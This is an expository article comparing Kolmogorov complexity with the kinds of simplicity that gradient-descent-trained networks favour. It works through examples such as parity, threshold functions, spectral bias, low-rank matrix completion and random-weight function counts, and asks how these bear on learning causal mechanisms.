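# Kolmogorov complexity and what gradient descent finds simple

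## What is being compared, and why does it matter for causal mechanisms?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. By this measure, an object is simple if a short program produces it. Neural networks trained by gradient descent, the method behind most current machine learning, also tend to learn simple functions, but "simple" has several other meanings there, such as varying slowly as the input changes.

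A well-known claim in the study of cause and effect is that the true causal account of a system is also its shortest description in Kolmogorov's sense. If so, networks that favoured short descriptions might also favour the true causal account without being explicitly trained to. Whether they do depends on how closely the kind of simplicity gradient descent favours matches Kolmogorov's.

### The shortest program

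Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give a one-line loop that prints a string of ten thousand ones. Apart from a few fixed symbols, the loop only has to contain the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. The first ten thousand binary digits of π look like coin flips, but they also have a short program, because a fixed routine can compute any number of digits. Ten thousand real coin flips almost certainly have no short program, because there are too few short programs to cover all the possible strings. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so among strings of length n, fewer than one in 2^k have a program more than k bits shorter than the string itself. For nearly all strings, the best program amounts to "print the following" and then the whole string. Grünwald and Vitányi stress that this count holds for every uniquely decodable code, whatever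 the programming language.

In symbols, fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. Then

K(x) = the smallest length of a program p such that U(p) = x.

Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. It is tiny if y is a copy of x, and about as large as K(x) if y is unrelated to x.

The complexity of a function, K(f), is likewise the length of the shortest program that, given any x, prints f(x). Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, define the complexity of a probability distribution similarly, as the length of the shortest program that computes an outcome's probability from the outcome. A function that takes 30 bits and returns one is a table of 2^30 answers, or about a billion bits. By the counting argument, most such functions have no program much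 shorter than the table, so any function that a person could write in a page of code is a rare exception.

All of this depends on the choice of U, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages there is a constant C such that the two versions of K differ by at most C for every string. The proof uses a compiler. If we take the shortest Java program for x and put a Java compiler written in Lisp in front of it, we get a Lisp program for x that is longer by only the length of the compiler. The same works in the other direction. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), using Lisp and Python as the pair, makes the usual comment that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

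That is enough for statements about ever longer strings, but it helps little with a single small function. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that if one fixes the string first and then picks the two languages, the two values of K can differ by any amount. One can always invent a language in which a given function is a single built-in command. So a claim that one particular function has a lower K than another needs some further reason to think that the order would be the same in another language.

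A second difficulty is that no program can compute K. Suppose one could. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first string whose K is at least n. This program needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions, plus the bits to write down n (about 20 if n is a million), so for large enough n its length is less than n bits. But no program shorter than n bits can print that string, which is a contradiction.

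K does have computable upper bounds. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a search that runs every program up to roughly the length of x for t steps and records the length of the shortest one that has printed x. As t grows, this estimate never increases, and it eventually reaches K(x). But there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program that prints x may still be running. In practice, people compress the data with a program such as gzip and count the bits in the compressed file. This works if the compressor can detect the regularities in the data. It fails for the digits of π, which have small K but almost no regularities that a general-purpose compressor can find.

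### From short programs to learning

K becomes a theory of learning when it supplies a prior, a set of weights on the candidate hypotheses before any data come in. If the computer U is fed a program made of fair coin flips, a particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The universal prior gives x the probability that U prints it, which is the sum of these terms over all programs that print x. The shortest program accounts for much of the sum, and Leonid Levin proved that K(x) equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the prior probability, up to a constant. For functions, the prior gives f a weight of about 2^(−K(f)), so each additional bit in f's shortest program halves the weight.

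A learner that started from this prior would predict very well. Sterkenburg derives a bound for any learner that, like this one, averages the predictions of many rules and reweights the rules as data arrive. The learner's loss on each outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. Its total loss exceeds that of any single rule in the mixture by at most minus the logarithm of that rule's starting weight. With universal weights and a rule f that is always right, the total loss is at most about K(f) bits, however long the data run on. Each wrong guess on a yes-or-no question adds at least one bit, so the learner makes at most about K(f) mistakes. But the learner is uncomputable, and Sterkenburg points out that every computable approximation loses the guarantee of success on all computable patterns, which was the reason to want this learner.

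The minimum description length principle (MDL) is a practical version of Kolmogorov complexity. In two-part MDL, people pick a code for hypotheses and a code for data, then choose the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H). *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* defines L(H) as the number of bits that describe the hypothesis, and L(D|H) as the number of bits that describe the data given the hypothesis. A hypothesis that is too crude leaves much of the data to describe, while one that is too elaborate adds more bits to L(H) than it saves in L(D|H). The total depends on the chosen code, and this dependence is serious for neural networks, which have no description length until someone decides how to encode them. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that encoding a network's weights requires rounding them to some precision, and that the choice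 of precision shifts the balance between the two terms.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Gradient descent trains the network by running it on some examples, measuring the error with a loss function, computing whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats these steps thousands or millions of times, and none of them uses the length of a program.

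Yet the procedure must favour some functions over others. A thousand labelled examples of a 30-bit function leave more than a billion inputs without a label, and the data are consistent with any way of labelling them. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it end up with one of these functions rather than another. For a network, it comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the details of the training steps. Sterkenburg treats it as a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning method needs such a bias, and that a bias that helps in some circumstances hurts in others. He also observes that every predictor corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, so every predictor has a simplicity bias under some code. The claim that "networks prefer simple functions" therefore has content only if the measure of simplicity is chosen in advance.

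### Causes and short descriptions

A causal mechanism is the rule that produces a variable from its direct causes, represented statistically by the conditional distribution of the effect given the cause. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (Marx and Vreeken, 2021) illustrates this with the altitude and temperature of cities. We can describe their joint distribution by giving the distribution of altitudes and how temperature depends on altitude, or by giving the distribution of temperatures and how altitude depends on temperature. Both descriptions, or factorisations, give the same joint distribution, so passively collected data cannot make one fit better than the other. But only the first follows the causal direction, because raising a city's altitude would cool it, whereas heating the city would not change its altitude.

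Janzing and Schölkopf claim that the causal factorisation is the shorter one. They imagine a source that emits values of the cause and a machine that turns each value into an effect. If nobody adjusted the machine to suit the source, knowing how one works doesn't help describe the other, so the shortest description of the whole is the two separate descriptions put end to end. This is an informal version of the postulate of algorithmic independence of conditionals. In the reverse direction, the two parts usually share information, and describing them separately repeats it.

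In their example, X is a fair coin with values −1 and 1, and Y is drawn from a bell curve of width σ centred at μ + λ when X is 1 and at μ − λ when X is −1. In the causal direction, the coin takes almost no information to describe, and the machine takes three numbers, μ, λ and σ. In the reverse direction, the distribution of Y has two humps and takes all three numbers to describe. The rule for guessing X from Y is an S-shaped curve, whose position is again μ and whose steepness depends on λ/σ². That makes five numbers instead of three, or 80 bits instead of 48 if each takes 16. The curve also has to match the humps, because if it shifts even a little, the joint distribution is no longer a pair of bell curves. Such a match between a source and a machine would be an odd coincidence if Y were the cause.

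The claim is a postulate about how nature is put together, so no theorem guarantees it, and it has known exceptions. Marx and Vreeken mention a linear relation where both the cause and the noise follow a bell curve, which makes the reverse direction look just as independent. The advantage of the causal direction is also limited. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the reverse description is at most twice as long as the causal one, up to a constant. The claim only compares the two directions, so it doesn't imply that each mechanism is short. In another of their examples, the mechanism is a list of random settings with no short description, and the causal description is still shorter than the reverse one.

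If causal mechanisms have short descriptions and networks prefer simple functions, a network should come to prefer the causal mechanism, but only if the functions with short descriptions are mostly the same ones that networks prefer. Learning the mechanism would be useful because it stays the same when the distribution of its inputs changes, so the network would continue to give correct answers.

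### A one-line function that networks miss

They do not always. Here are two functions of 30 input bits.

Parity returns 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd and 0 if it is even. In Python this is `sum(x) % 2`, which is ten characters, or 80 bits at eight bits per character.

A linear threshold function multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and returns 1 if the sum is above zero. Choose the 30 weights at random, with 16 bits each. The program is again about a line long, but it has to contain the weights, and those take 30 × 16 = 480 bits. By the counting argument, the chance that some cleverer encoding saves more than 20 of these bits is less than one in a million. (Could many different lists of weights give the same function, so that a shorter list would do? Hardly. With a billion possible inputs, thousands of weighted sums typically lie within one step of zero, and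 even the smallest change to a weight alters some answers.)

This comparison holds for any ordinary choice of language. The invariance theorem alone doesn't guarantee this, because the 400-bit gap is smaller than any real compiler. But parity has a short program in every ordinary language, while the threshold function's weights are random, so a language that existed before they were drawn is unlikely to have them built in. For an ideal learner with the universal prior and Python as its language, the bound on mistakes would be around 80 for parity and somewhat over 480 for the threshold function.

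A standard network trained by gradient descent does the opposite. It soon predicts new cases of the threshold function accurately after training on a few thousand random examples. With as many examples of parity, it can memorise them but typically does no better than chance on new inputs. A guess that ignores even one of the 30 bits is right exactly half the time, so training can't improve accuracy by learning a few bits at a time.

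The network has not really learned 480 bits, since rounding the weights to four bits each shortens the description to 120 bits and, by a rough estimate, changes the answer on only two or three inputs in a hundred. With few examples, two-part MDL would also select the rounded weights. The order stays the same, because 120 bits is still more than 80. However, K does not measure whether a function has approximations with short descriptions on the way to the exact one.

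K also ignores running time. A program that needs longer than the age of the universe counts the same as one of equal length that finishes at once. But running time doesn't explain why gradient descent fails on parity, which takes only 29 additions and a remainder. Network size doesn't explain it either, since a single hidden layer of 30 threshold units, each of which detects whether at least a certain number of inputs are on, is enough to compute parity. The weights that solve the problem exist, but gradient descent doesn't find them. K also ignores how hard a program is to find. Vitányi's exhaustive search would eventually find parity, but there are about 10^24 bit strings of length 80 to try. Gradient descent avoids such a search by considering only small changes to its current weights, so what it can learn depends on whether a series of these changes leads to a solution.

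Causal mechanisms can be hard to find in the same way. Janzing and Schölkopf use encryption as their example. A plain text and a key cause the encrypted text through a program of modest length, so the conditional K of the encrypted text given the plain text is at most about the length of the key plus that program. If the cipher is as secure as cryptographers believe good ciphers are, no efficient method can tell the encrypted text from random symbols without the key. No practical learner, including gradient descent, will then discover the causal link from the texts, even though it has a short description. However, people design ciphers to hide the rule, which isn't true of natural mechanisms such as the weather.

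## Which functions does gradient descent learn first, and do they have short descriptions?

Most rules in nature are easier to discover than a cipher, and researchers have found several properties that predict which of these ordinary functions gradient descent learns early. Gradient descent tends to learn a function early if the function varies slowly, has low rank, separates its classes with a straight boundary, or depends on only a few inputs at a time. These properties work through different mechanisms and relate differently to description length.

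### Slow waves before fast ones

Any reasonable curve on an interval is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten such waves, sampled at 200 points, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles over the interval. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first and the high-frequency ones last, a tendency called spectral bias. The order stayed the same when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest-frequency one, so the network was not only removing the largest part of the error first.

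For very wide networks, we can derive it in a few lines. Let f(x) be the network's output and e_i = f(x_i) − y_i its error on training example i. With the loss ½ Σ e_i² and a small learning rate η (the step size), gradient descent changes the weights θ at the rate

dθ/dt = −η Σ_i e_i ∇f(x_i),

where ∇f(x_i) lists how much each weight affects the output at x_i. Changing the weights to correct one example also changes the output at the others. The error at x_j therefore changes at the rate

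de_j/dt = −η Σ_i Θ(x_j, x_i) e_i, with Θ(x_j, x_i) = ∇f(x_j) · ∇f(x_i).

Θ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a correction at x_i carries over to x_j. It normally changes during training. In a very wide network, however, each weight barely moves, so Θ stays almost fixed and the equation becomes linear. It then has eigenvectors φ_k, which are patterns of error that Θ rescales by a factor λ_k without changing their shape. If c_k is the amount of pattern φ_k in the error, then dc_k/dt = −η λ_k c_k, and so

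c_k(t) = c_k(0) exp(−η λ_k t).

A pattern with half the eigenvalue of another takes twice as long to shrink by the same factor. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang et al., 2019) proves a version of this decomposition.

It remains to explain why slow waves have large eigenvalues. Suppose the inputs lie evenly around a circle and Θ depends only on the distance u between two inputs, through a function g(u). The eigenvectors are then sine and cosine waves, and up to a constant

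λ_k = ∫ g(u) cos(ku) du.

Typically g is a bump, because a correction at one input affects nearby inputs more than distant ones. For a slow wave, cos(ku) is close to 1 across the bump, so the integral is large. For a fast wave, cos(ku) changes sign many times within the bump, so the contributions nearly cancel. Slow waves are easier to learn because neighbouring points need the same correction, so fixing one helps fix the other. On a fast wave, neighbouring points need opposite corrections. Cao and colleagues found the same order on a sphere, where slowly varying patterns (low-degree spherical harmonics) are learned more easily.

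The difference in speed depends on how sharply g peaks. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of the heat kernel, whose eigenvalues λ_k fall off exponentially in k². With a more sharply peaked kernel, the eigenvalues may fall only as 1/k², in which case a wave of frequency 1000 takes 2,500 times as long to learn as one of frequency 20.

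The derivation assumes that the kernel stays fixed, which is only approximately true of real networks, so *Spectral methods* (2026) describes it as an explanation for certain situations. The strength of the bias also varies with the training method. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) predicts a stronger bias with smooth activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each unit), small learning rates and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

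Networks can also learn higher frequencies before lower ones. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) analyses networks whose input is a long list of features computed from x. With suitable features, the bump g becomes a bump multiplied by a wave of a chosen frequency μ. The integral for λ_k is then largest when k is near μ, so the network learns frequencies near μ before low ones. Rahaman and colleagues had already found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a complicated curve or surface within the input space. How quickly a network learns a function therefore depends on how the inputs are encoded. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the encoding much less, because changing the encoding changes K(f) by at most the length of a program that translates between the old and new encodings.

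Gradient descent does not always learn the function with the shorter description first. The function sin(1000x) has a high frequency but a short description, since the code `sin(1000*x)` takes 11 characters, or 88 bits. The sum c₁ sin(x) + c₂ sin(2x) + … + c₂₀ sin(20x), with 20 random 16-bit coefficients, has only low frequencies, but by the counting argument its description almost certainly takes about 320 bits for the coefficients alone. An ideal learner with the universal prior would favour sin(1000x), while gradient descent on an ordinary network fits the 20 low-frequency waves first.

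Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-Frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, trained a three-layer network on a similar function, the sawtooth wave that maps x to the fractional part of ax, where a is a random whole number below some limit A. They used 1,000 examples with x between −100 and 100. For large A, the network's squared error never fell below 1/12, the error it would get by always answering ½. The training points were about 0.2 apart on average, so for large a the wave had many teeth between neighbouring points, and no method that fills gaps smoothly could have predicted them. A search through short formulas could have predicted them, because a few precise examples rule out nearly every wrong value of a.

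Smoothness and description length agree to some extent. A function made of m slow waves needs only m coefficients, which take far fewer bits than a table of its values. This gives an upper limit on K but no lower limit, since a function with many fast waves may still have a short formula. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), who studied the functions that networks with random weights compute, call smoothness "clearly a very rough measure of the Kolmogorov complexity" in *Neural Networks are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*.

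### Large singular values grow first

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. Any matrix W can be written as a sum of terms σ_r u_r v_rᵀ, where the u_r are unit vectors orthogonal to each other, the v_r are too, and the numbers σ_r ≥ 0 are the singular values of W. Each term with σ_r > 0 has rank one, and the rank of W is the number of these terms.

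Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, studied matrix completion, where a learner sees some entries of a matrix and has to fill in the rest. They wrote W as a product of L matrices, W = W_L ⋯ W_1, which amounts to a network with L layers and no nonlinear steps. They then trained all the factors by gradient descent on the visible entries. For very small steps and factors that start out balanced (as they approximately do when all weights start near zero), they proved that each singular value changes at the rate

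dσ_r/dt = L · σ_r^(2 − 2/L) · g_r.

Here g_r measures how strongly the loss pulls on that piece. In symbols, g_r = −⟨∇ℓ(W), u_r v_rᵀ⟩, where ℓ is the loss.

With one layer the exponent is zero, so a singular value's size doesn't affect how fast it grows. With two layers its growth rate is proportional to σ_r, and with many layers it is nearly proportional to σ_r², so small singular values grow slowly.

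Suppose two singular values start at 0.001, and the loss pulls on one with constant strength 1 and on the other with strength ½. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached 0.5 with one layer, 0.032 with two layers and 0.006 with three. If the first piece alone fits the visible entries, the pull on both vanishes and the second stays close to zero. Otherwise, the second eventually grows quickly too. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) describes the result as singular values that rise one after another, each after a long slow start. Training adds one rank at a time and stops once the data fit.

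Arora and colleagues tested this on random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. When only a few entries were visible, products of three or four matrices filled in the missing entries much more accurately than products of two. When they trained on 10,000 film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, the singular values again grew slowly at first and then rose suddenly.

When few entries were visible, Arora and colleagues found that gradient descent reached solutions with a lower effective rank but a higher nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) than the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. This conflicts with an earlier conjecture that gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm. In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) constructed counterexamples to the conjecture. They argued that, with two factors and starting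 weights extremely close to zero, gradient descent is equivalent to a greedy method that raises the rank step by step. With three or more factors, the starting weights need not be so small. All of these results concern networks without nonlinear steps, so they may not hold for ordinary networks.

Low rank shortens a matrix's description if the entries have no other pattern. Describing a random n × n matrix takes n² numbers, while describing a random matrix of rank one takes about 2n. For n = 100 and 16 bits per number, that is 160,000 bits against 3,200. But the n × n identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has the highest possible rank, yet its description needs only a fixed instruction and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. In a language with a matrix library, `eye(100)` is eight characters, or 64 bits.

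A random fifth of the entries of the 100 × 100 identity matrix contains about 20 of the ones and 1,980 zeros. A learner that preferred short programs would soon guess the diagonal from these entries, but gradient descent on a matrix product would miss most of the other 80 ones. When a row's diagonal entry is hidden, every visible entry in that row is zero, so the loss never pulls the row's weights away from their starting values near zero, and the prediction for the hidden entry is also about zero. The same method would typically recover nearly all of the random rank-one matrix from a similar share of its entries, because it has only about 200 numbers to find.

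### Straight boundaries and wide margins

The simplest network for classification is a linear classifier. It computes a linear threshold function, so the boundary between its two classes is a straight line, or a flat plane in higher dimensions. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) tested whether deep networks first learn something close to a linear classifier.

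In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, from the last five. They stopped when the network first matched the accuracy of a linear classifier. At that step, the linear classifier already supplied a 0.80 share of the network's information about the labels. The share was 0.31 when they replaced the linear classifier with one that had the same accuracy but made its mistakes at random. The network had therefore learned much the same thing as the linear classifier, and had not just reached the same accuracy. It kept this knowledge during later training, while it learned to classify images that a linear rule gets wrong.

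The experiment supports the idea that complexity grows during training, but it doesn't identify the measure of complexity. Nakkiran and colleagues write that the right measure is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights. The measure is unlikely to be description length, because a linear classifier for these images has 3,072 weights, one for each colour value of each pixel, which take about 49,000 bits at 16 bits per weight.

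Several straight boundaries may separate the same training examples. Arora and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent on linear networks of any depth approaches the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the distance to the nearest example. This happens because the usual classification loss falls roughly as e^(−m), where m is an example's distance from the boundary times the size of the weights. Larger weights lower the loss even after every answer is correct, so training keeps enlarging them. Once the weights have size 20, an example at distance 1 contributes about e^(−20) to the loss and an example at distance 1.5 about e^(−30), which is some 22,000 times less. Almost all of the gradient then comes from the nearest examples, and following it moves the boundary away from them.

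For linear classifiers, gradient descent's bias toward wide margins partly agrees with a preference for short descriptions. Suppose the weight vector has length one, the margin is γ, and no input vector is longer than R. Then changing the weight vector by less than γ/R doesn't change how any training input is classified. A wider margin therefore allows coarser rounding of the weights, and coarser weights take fewer bits to describe. But this argument only compares linear classifiers with one another. No linear classifier can compute the parity of two bits, which puts opposite corners of a square in the same class, even though parity has a very short program.

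### Low degree and low sensitivity

Functions of bits have their own version of frequency, called degree. If we write each bit as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, every function of n bits can be expressed in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of bits. The function's degree is the number of bits in the longest product with a nonzero weight. For example, the majority vote of three bits is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), which has degree 3. The parity of 30 bits is the product of all 30, so it has degree 30.

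Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, asked what a network does with inputs of a kind that never occurs in training. In one example, the network learns the majority vote of three people, but the first two never both vote −1 in the training data. Many functions fit such data. They predict that training finds the one with as little weight as possible on high-degree products, which they call the min-degree interpolator. In this example it is

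½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃).

This function has degree 2, and with it the network would fit every training example without learning majority rule. If the first two people vote −1 and the third votes +1, which never occurs in training, the function returns +1, though the majority is −1.

Abbe and colleagues proved that training finds the min-degree interpolator for three simplified kinds of model, two of them linear networks. In experiments, they found that encoder-only transformers also tend towards it. The effect is weaker with very large learning rates and in some other architectures.

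A transformer does not always learn the min-degree interpolator, the lowest-degree polynomial that fits its training data. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a transformer that learned AND, which is true only if every input bit is on, from data in which the last five bits never changed. The min-degree interpolator ignores those five bits, because including them would raise the degree without improving the fit, but the transformer learned the AND of all the bits. The function it learned also has the shorter description in Python, `all(x)` rather than `all(x[:-5])`. The paper explains the result using RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations a transformer can easily carry out, and in which AND of all the bits takes one line.

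Degree alone doesn't determine how long training takes. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) define a measure called the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new variables a learner has to discover at once if it learns the function's products in the best order. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, because each product adds one variable to those already found. The function x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3, because its only product introduces all three variables at once. For functions of a few variables hidden among d inputs, they conjecture that training time grows roughly as d^max(leap, 2), and they prove this for certain two-layer networks under technical assumptions.

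With 1,000 inputs, gradient descent takes on the order of a million steps to learn the sum and a billion to learn the single product. Yet the product has the shorter program, since `x[17]*x[305]*x[842]` takes 152 bits and the sum takes 216 even when factored as `x[17]*(1+x[305]*(1+x[842]))`. For causal mechanisms, this suggests that gradient descent finds a rule more easily when each cause has some effect of its own than when only the combination matters, regardless of which rule has the shorter formula.

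Sensitivity, a closely related measure, is the number of single-bit changes that flip a function's output, averaged over inputs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes it as a counterpart of smoothness for functions of bits, and notes that sensitivity measures are mathematically tied to degree. For 30 bits, a linear threshold function has a sensitivity of at most about 4. A completely random function has about 15, since each change flips the output with probability one half, and parity has 30, since every change flips it. By this measure parity is more complex than a random function, although the random function takes about a billion bits to describe and parity takes 80.

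Two theoretical results help explain why transformers favour low sensitivity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that transformers which compute highly sensitive functions sit in very steep minima of the loss. A slight change to the weights raises the loss sharply, so training has trouble reaching such a point and staying there. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) shows that, with probability one, a transformer with random weights has some input, among those that are long enough, where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged.

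Under that theory, transformers should effectively be unable to learn FIRST, a function that returns the first bit of the input and ignores the rest. Its average sensitivity is only 1, but flipping the first bit always changes the output, so there is no input where every single-bit change is harmless. In the same paper's experiments, however, transformers learned FIRST at practical input lengths. The theorem concerns very long inputs, and these lengths are evidently too short for it to apply.

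A bias toward low-sensitivity functions can also stop a network from learning a true rule when the inputs contain errors, as measurements of causes often do. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) considers data where some input bits have flipped at random but the labels still come from the original bits. For a typical random function of a few bits, the best possible guess from the corrupted bits is less sensitive than the true function. Transformers generally fail to recover these random functions, although they succeed with several standard functions.

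### Simple statistics of the data

The measures so far describe the function that a network computes. Other research examines which properties of the training data a network uses at each stage of training. The mean of each pixel is a first-order statistic. The covariance of two pixels, which measures how they vary together, is second-order, and patterns among three or more pixels are higher-order.

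Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained copies of the same network on CIFAR-10 and on three imitations of it, and tested every copy on real CIFAR-10 images. The crudest imitation matched only the means and covariances of the pixels in each class, so its images looked like coloured noise. The other two came from image generators and were increasingly realistic. For about the first 50 steps, the copy trained on the crudest imitation was as accurate as the copy trained on real images. The copies trained on the other two matched the accuracy of the real-image copy for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. During the first 50 steps, a network seems to use little in the real images beyond means and covariances.

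Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this the other way round. They trained networks on real images and then edited test images so that the means and covariances of one class matched those of another. For example, an image of an aeroplane could be given the statistics of truck images and still look like an aeroplane. After about 1,000 steps, one kind of network assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they had been given, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. This share fell later in training as the networks came to rely on higher-order patterns.

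Language models also learn simpler statistics first. Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words), pairs and longer sequences correspond exactly to statistics of increasing order. They then tested the Pythia language models on artificial text. The models became good at predicting text that matched only single-token frequencies before text that also matched pair frequencies.

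A model can learn in this order without its function becoming more complex. Refinetti and colleagues also analysed a single artificial neuron, whose boundary is a straight line throughout training. At first its weights point along the difference between the class means. Then they adjust for the covariances, and finally for fourth-order statistics. The number of weights is the same at every stage, so a description that lists them doesn't get longer.

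Low-order statistics can take many bits to describe. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, and a table of their frequencies is very long even if most entries are close to zero. A high-order pattern can have a very short description. For example, if the label is the product of three random ±1 bits, the two classes have identical means and covariances and differ only in a third-order statistic.

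*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for more study of training dynamics, points out that neither spectral bias nor this preference for low-order statistics is a simple generalisation of the other; the first concerns the frequencies of the learned function and the second concerns the data. It also raises the possibility that networks merely favour patterns that occur often, and that in natural data these happen to be slowly varying and of low order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, reports the related finding that how often a person or thing appears in the training text shapes how a language model acquires facts about them. A fact about an obscure town can be as short as one about Paris, so length alone cannot account for when a model learns it. If the real cause is how often a pattern occurs, networks should learn a common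 causal mechanism early and a rare one late, even if their descriptions are equally short.

### The cases side by side

The table pairs functions that have short descriptions but are hard for gradient descent with functions that have longer descriptions but are easier. The bit counts use the codes above, with 8 bits per character of program and 16 bits per arbitrary number. The last column assumes a standard network, or a product of matrices for the matrix cases.

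| Function or matrix | Value on the network's measure | Description in bits | With gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(1000x) | frequency 1000 | 88 | late or not at all |
| 20 slow sine waves with random coefficients | highest frequency 20 | more than 320 | early |
| 100 × 100 identity matrix, one fifth visible | rank 100 | 64 | misses most of the hidden ones |
| random 100 × 100 matrix of rank one, one fifth visible | rank 1 | about 3,200 | recovers nearly all of it |
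| parity of 30 bits | degree 30, sensitivity 30 | 80 | no better than chance on new inputs |
| threshold function of 30 bits with random weights | sensitivity at most about 4 | more than 480 | accurate after a few thousand examples |
| x₁x₂x₃ among 1,000 inputs | leap 3 | 152 | about a billion steps (conjectured) |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ among 1,000 inputs | leap 1 | 216 | about a million steps (conjectured) |

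## Do networks favour functions with short descriptions?

The functions in this table are hand-picked, so they show that the two kinds of simplicity can differ, but not how often. For a broader test, researchers have given a network random weights, recorded which function it computes, and repeated this millions of times. The functions that come up most often have short descriptions, at least by the measures the researchers used, and a general result about random programs suggests why.

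### Random weights as random programs

Levin's result about the universal prior is known as the coding theorem. It limits from both sides the probability P(x) that a universal computer prints x when its program is made of coin flips:

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c).

The lower limit is the probability of the shortest program alone, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on x.

A network with random weights can be compared to a computer running a random program, with the architecture as the computer, the weights as the program and the function as the output. But the coding theorem doesn't cover networks, because they do a fixed amount of computation and always stop, so they aren't universal computers. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derived a weaker bound for maps of this kind in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*.

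Because such a map always stops, a program can run it on every possible input and count how many inputs lead to each output. That gives the exact probability P(x) of getting x from a random input. The program can then assign codewords to the outputs, shorter ones for common outputs, using about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits for x. An output that comes from one input in 1,024 gets a codeword of about 11 bits. Anyone who has the map and knows the number of inputs can recover x from its codeword with a fixed set of instructions, so

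K(x | map) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + c, which is the same as P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | map) + c).

If the map itself takes few bits to describe, K(x | map) is close to K(x). Since K is uncomputable, Dingle and colleagues then replace it with a computable stand-in K̃, such as the size of x after compression, and get

P(x) ≲ 2^(−a K̃(x) − b).

The constants a > 0 and b depend on the map but not on x. This last step is an assumption, which has been tested on several maps from science. For example, in a model of how 55-letter RNA strands fold, fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes account for half of all strands, and the bound describes the shapes' probabilities well.

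The bias towards simple outputs requires a simple map. Dingle and colleagues multiplied random strings of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s, and kept only the sign of each result. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler than the rest, because the matrix's 1,024 random entries determined which outputs were common. This setup resembles a network layer with fixed random weights and varying inputs. In the experiments on random networks, the weights vary instead, and the map is determined by the architecture alone, which takes few bits to describe.

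### Counting functions of seven bits

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis tried this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Their network had seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one output bit. The units were ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Seven bits have 128 possible settings, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such strings.

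They drew up to 10 billion sets of random weights. Some functions came up many times, although if all functions were equally likely, the chance of getting even one function twice would be about 1.5 in 10^19. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. By this formula, the most common function comes up about once in 89 draws. If the formula holds for all functions, including the vast majority that never appeared in the sample, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

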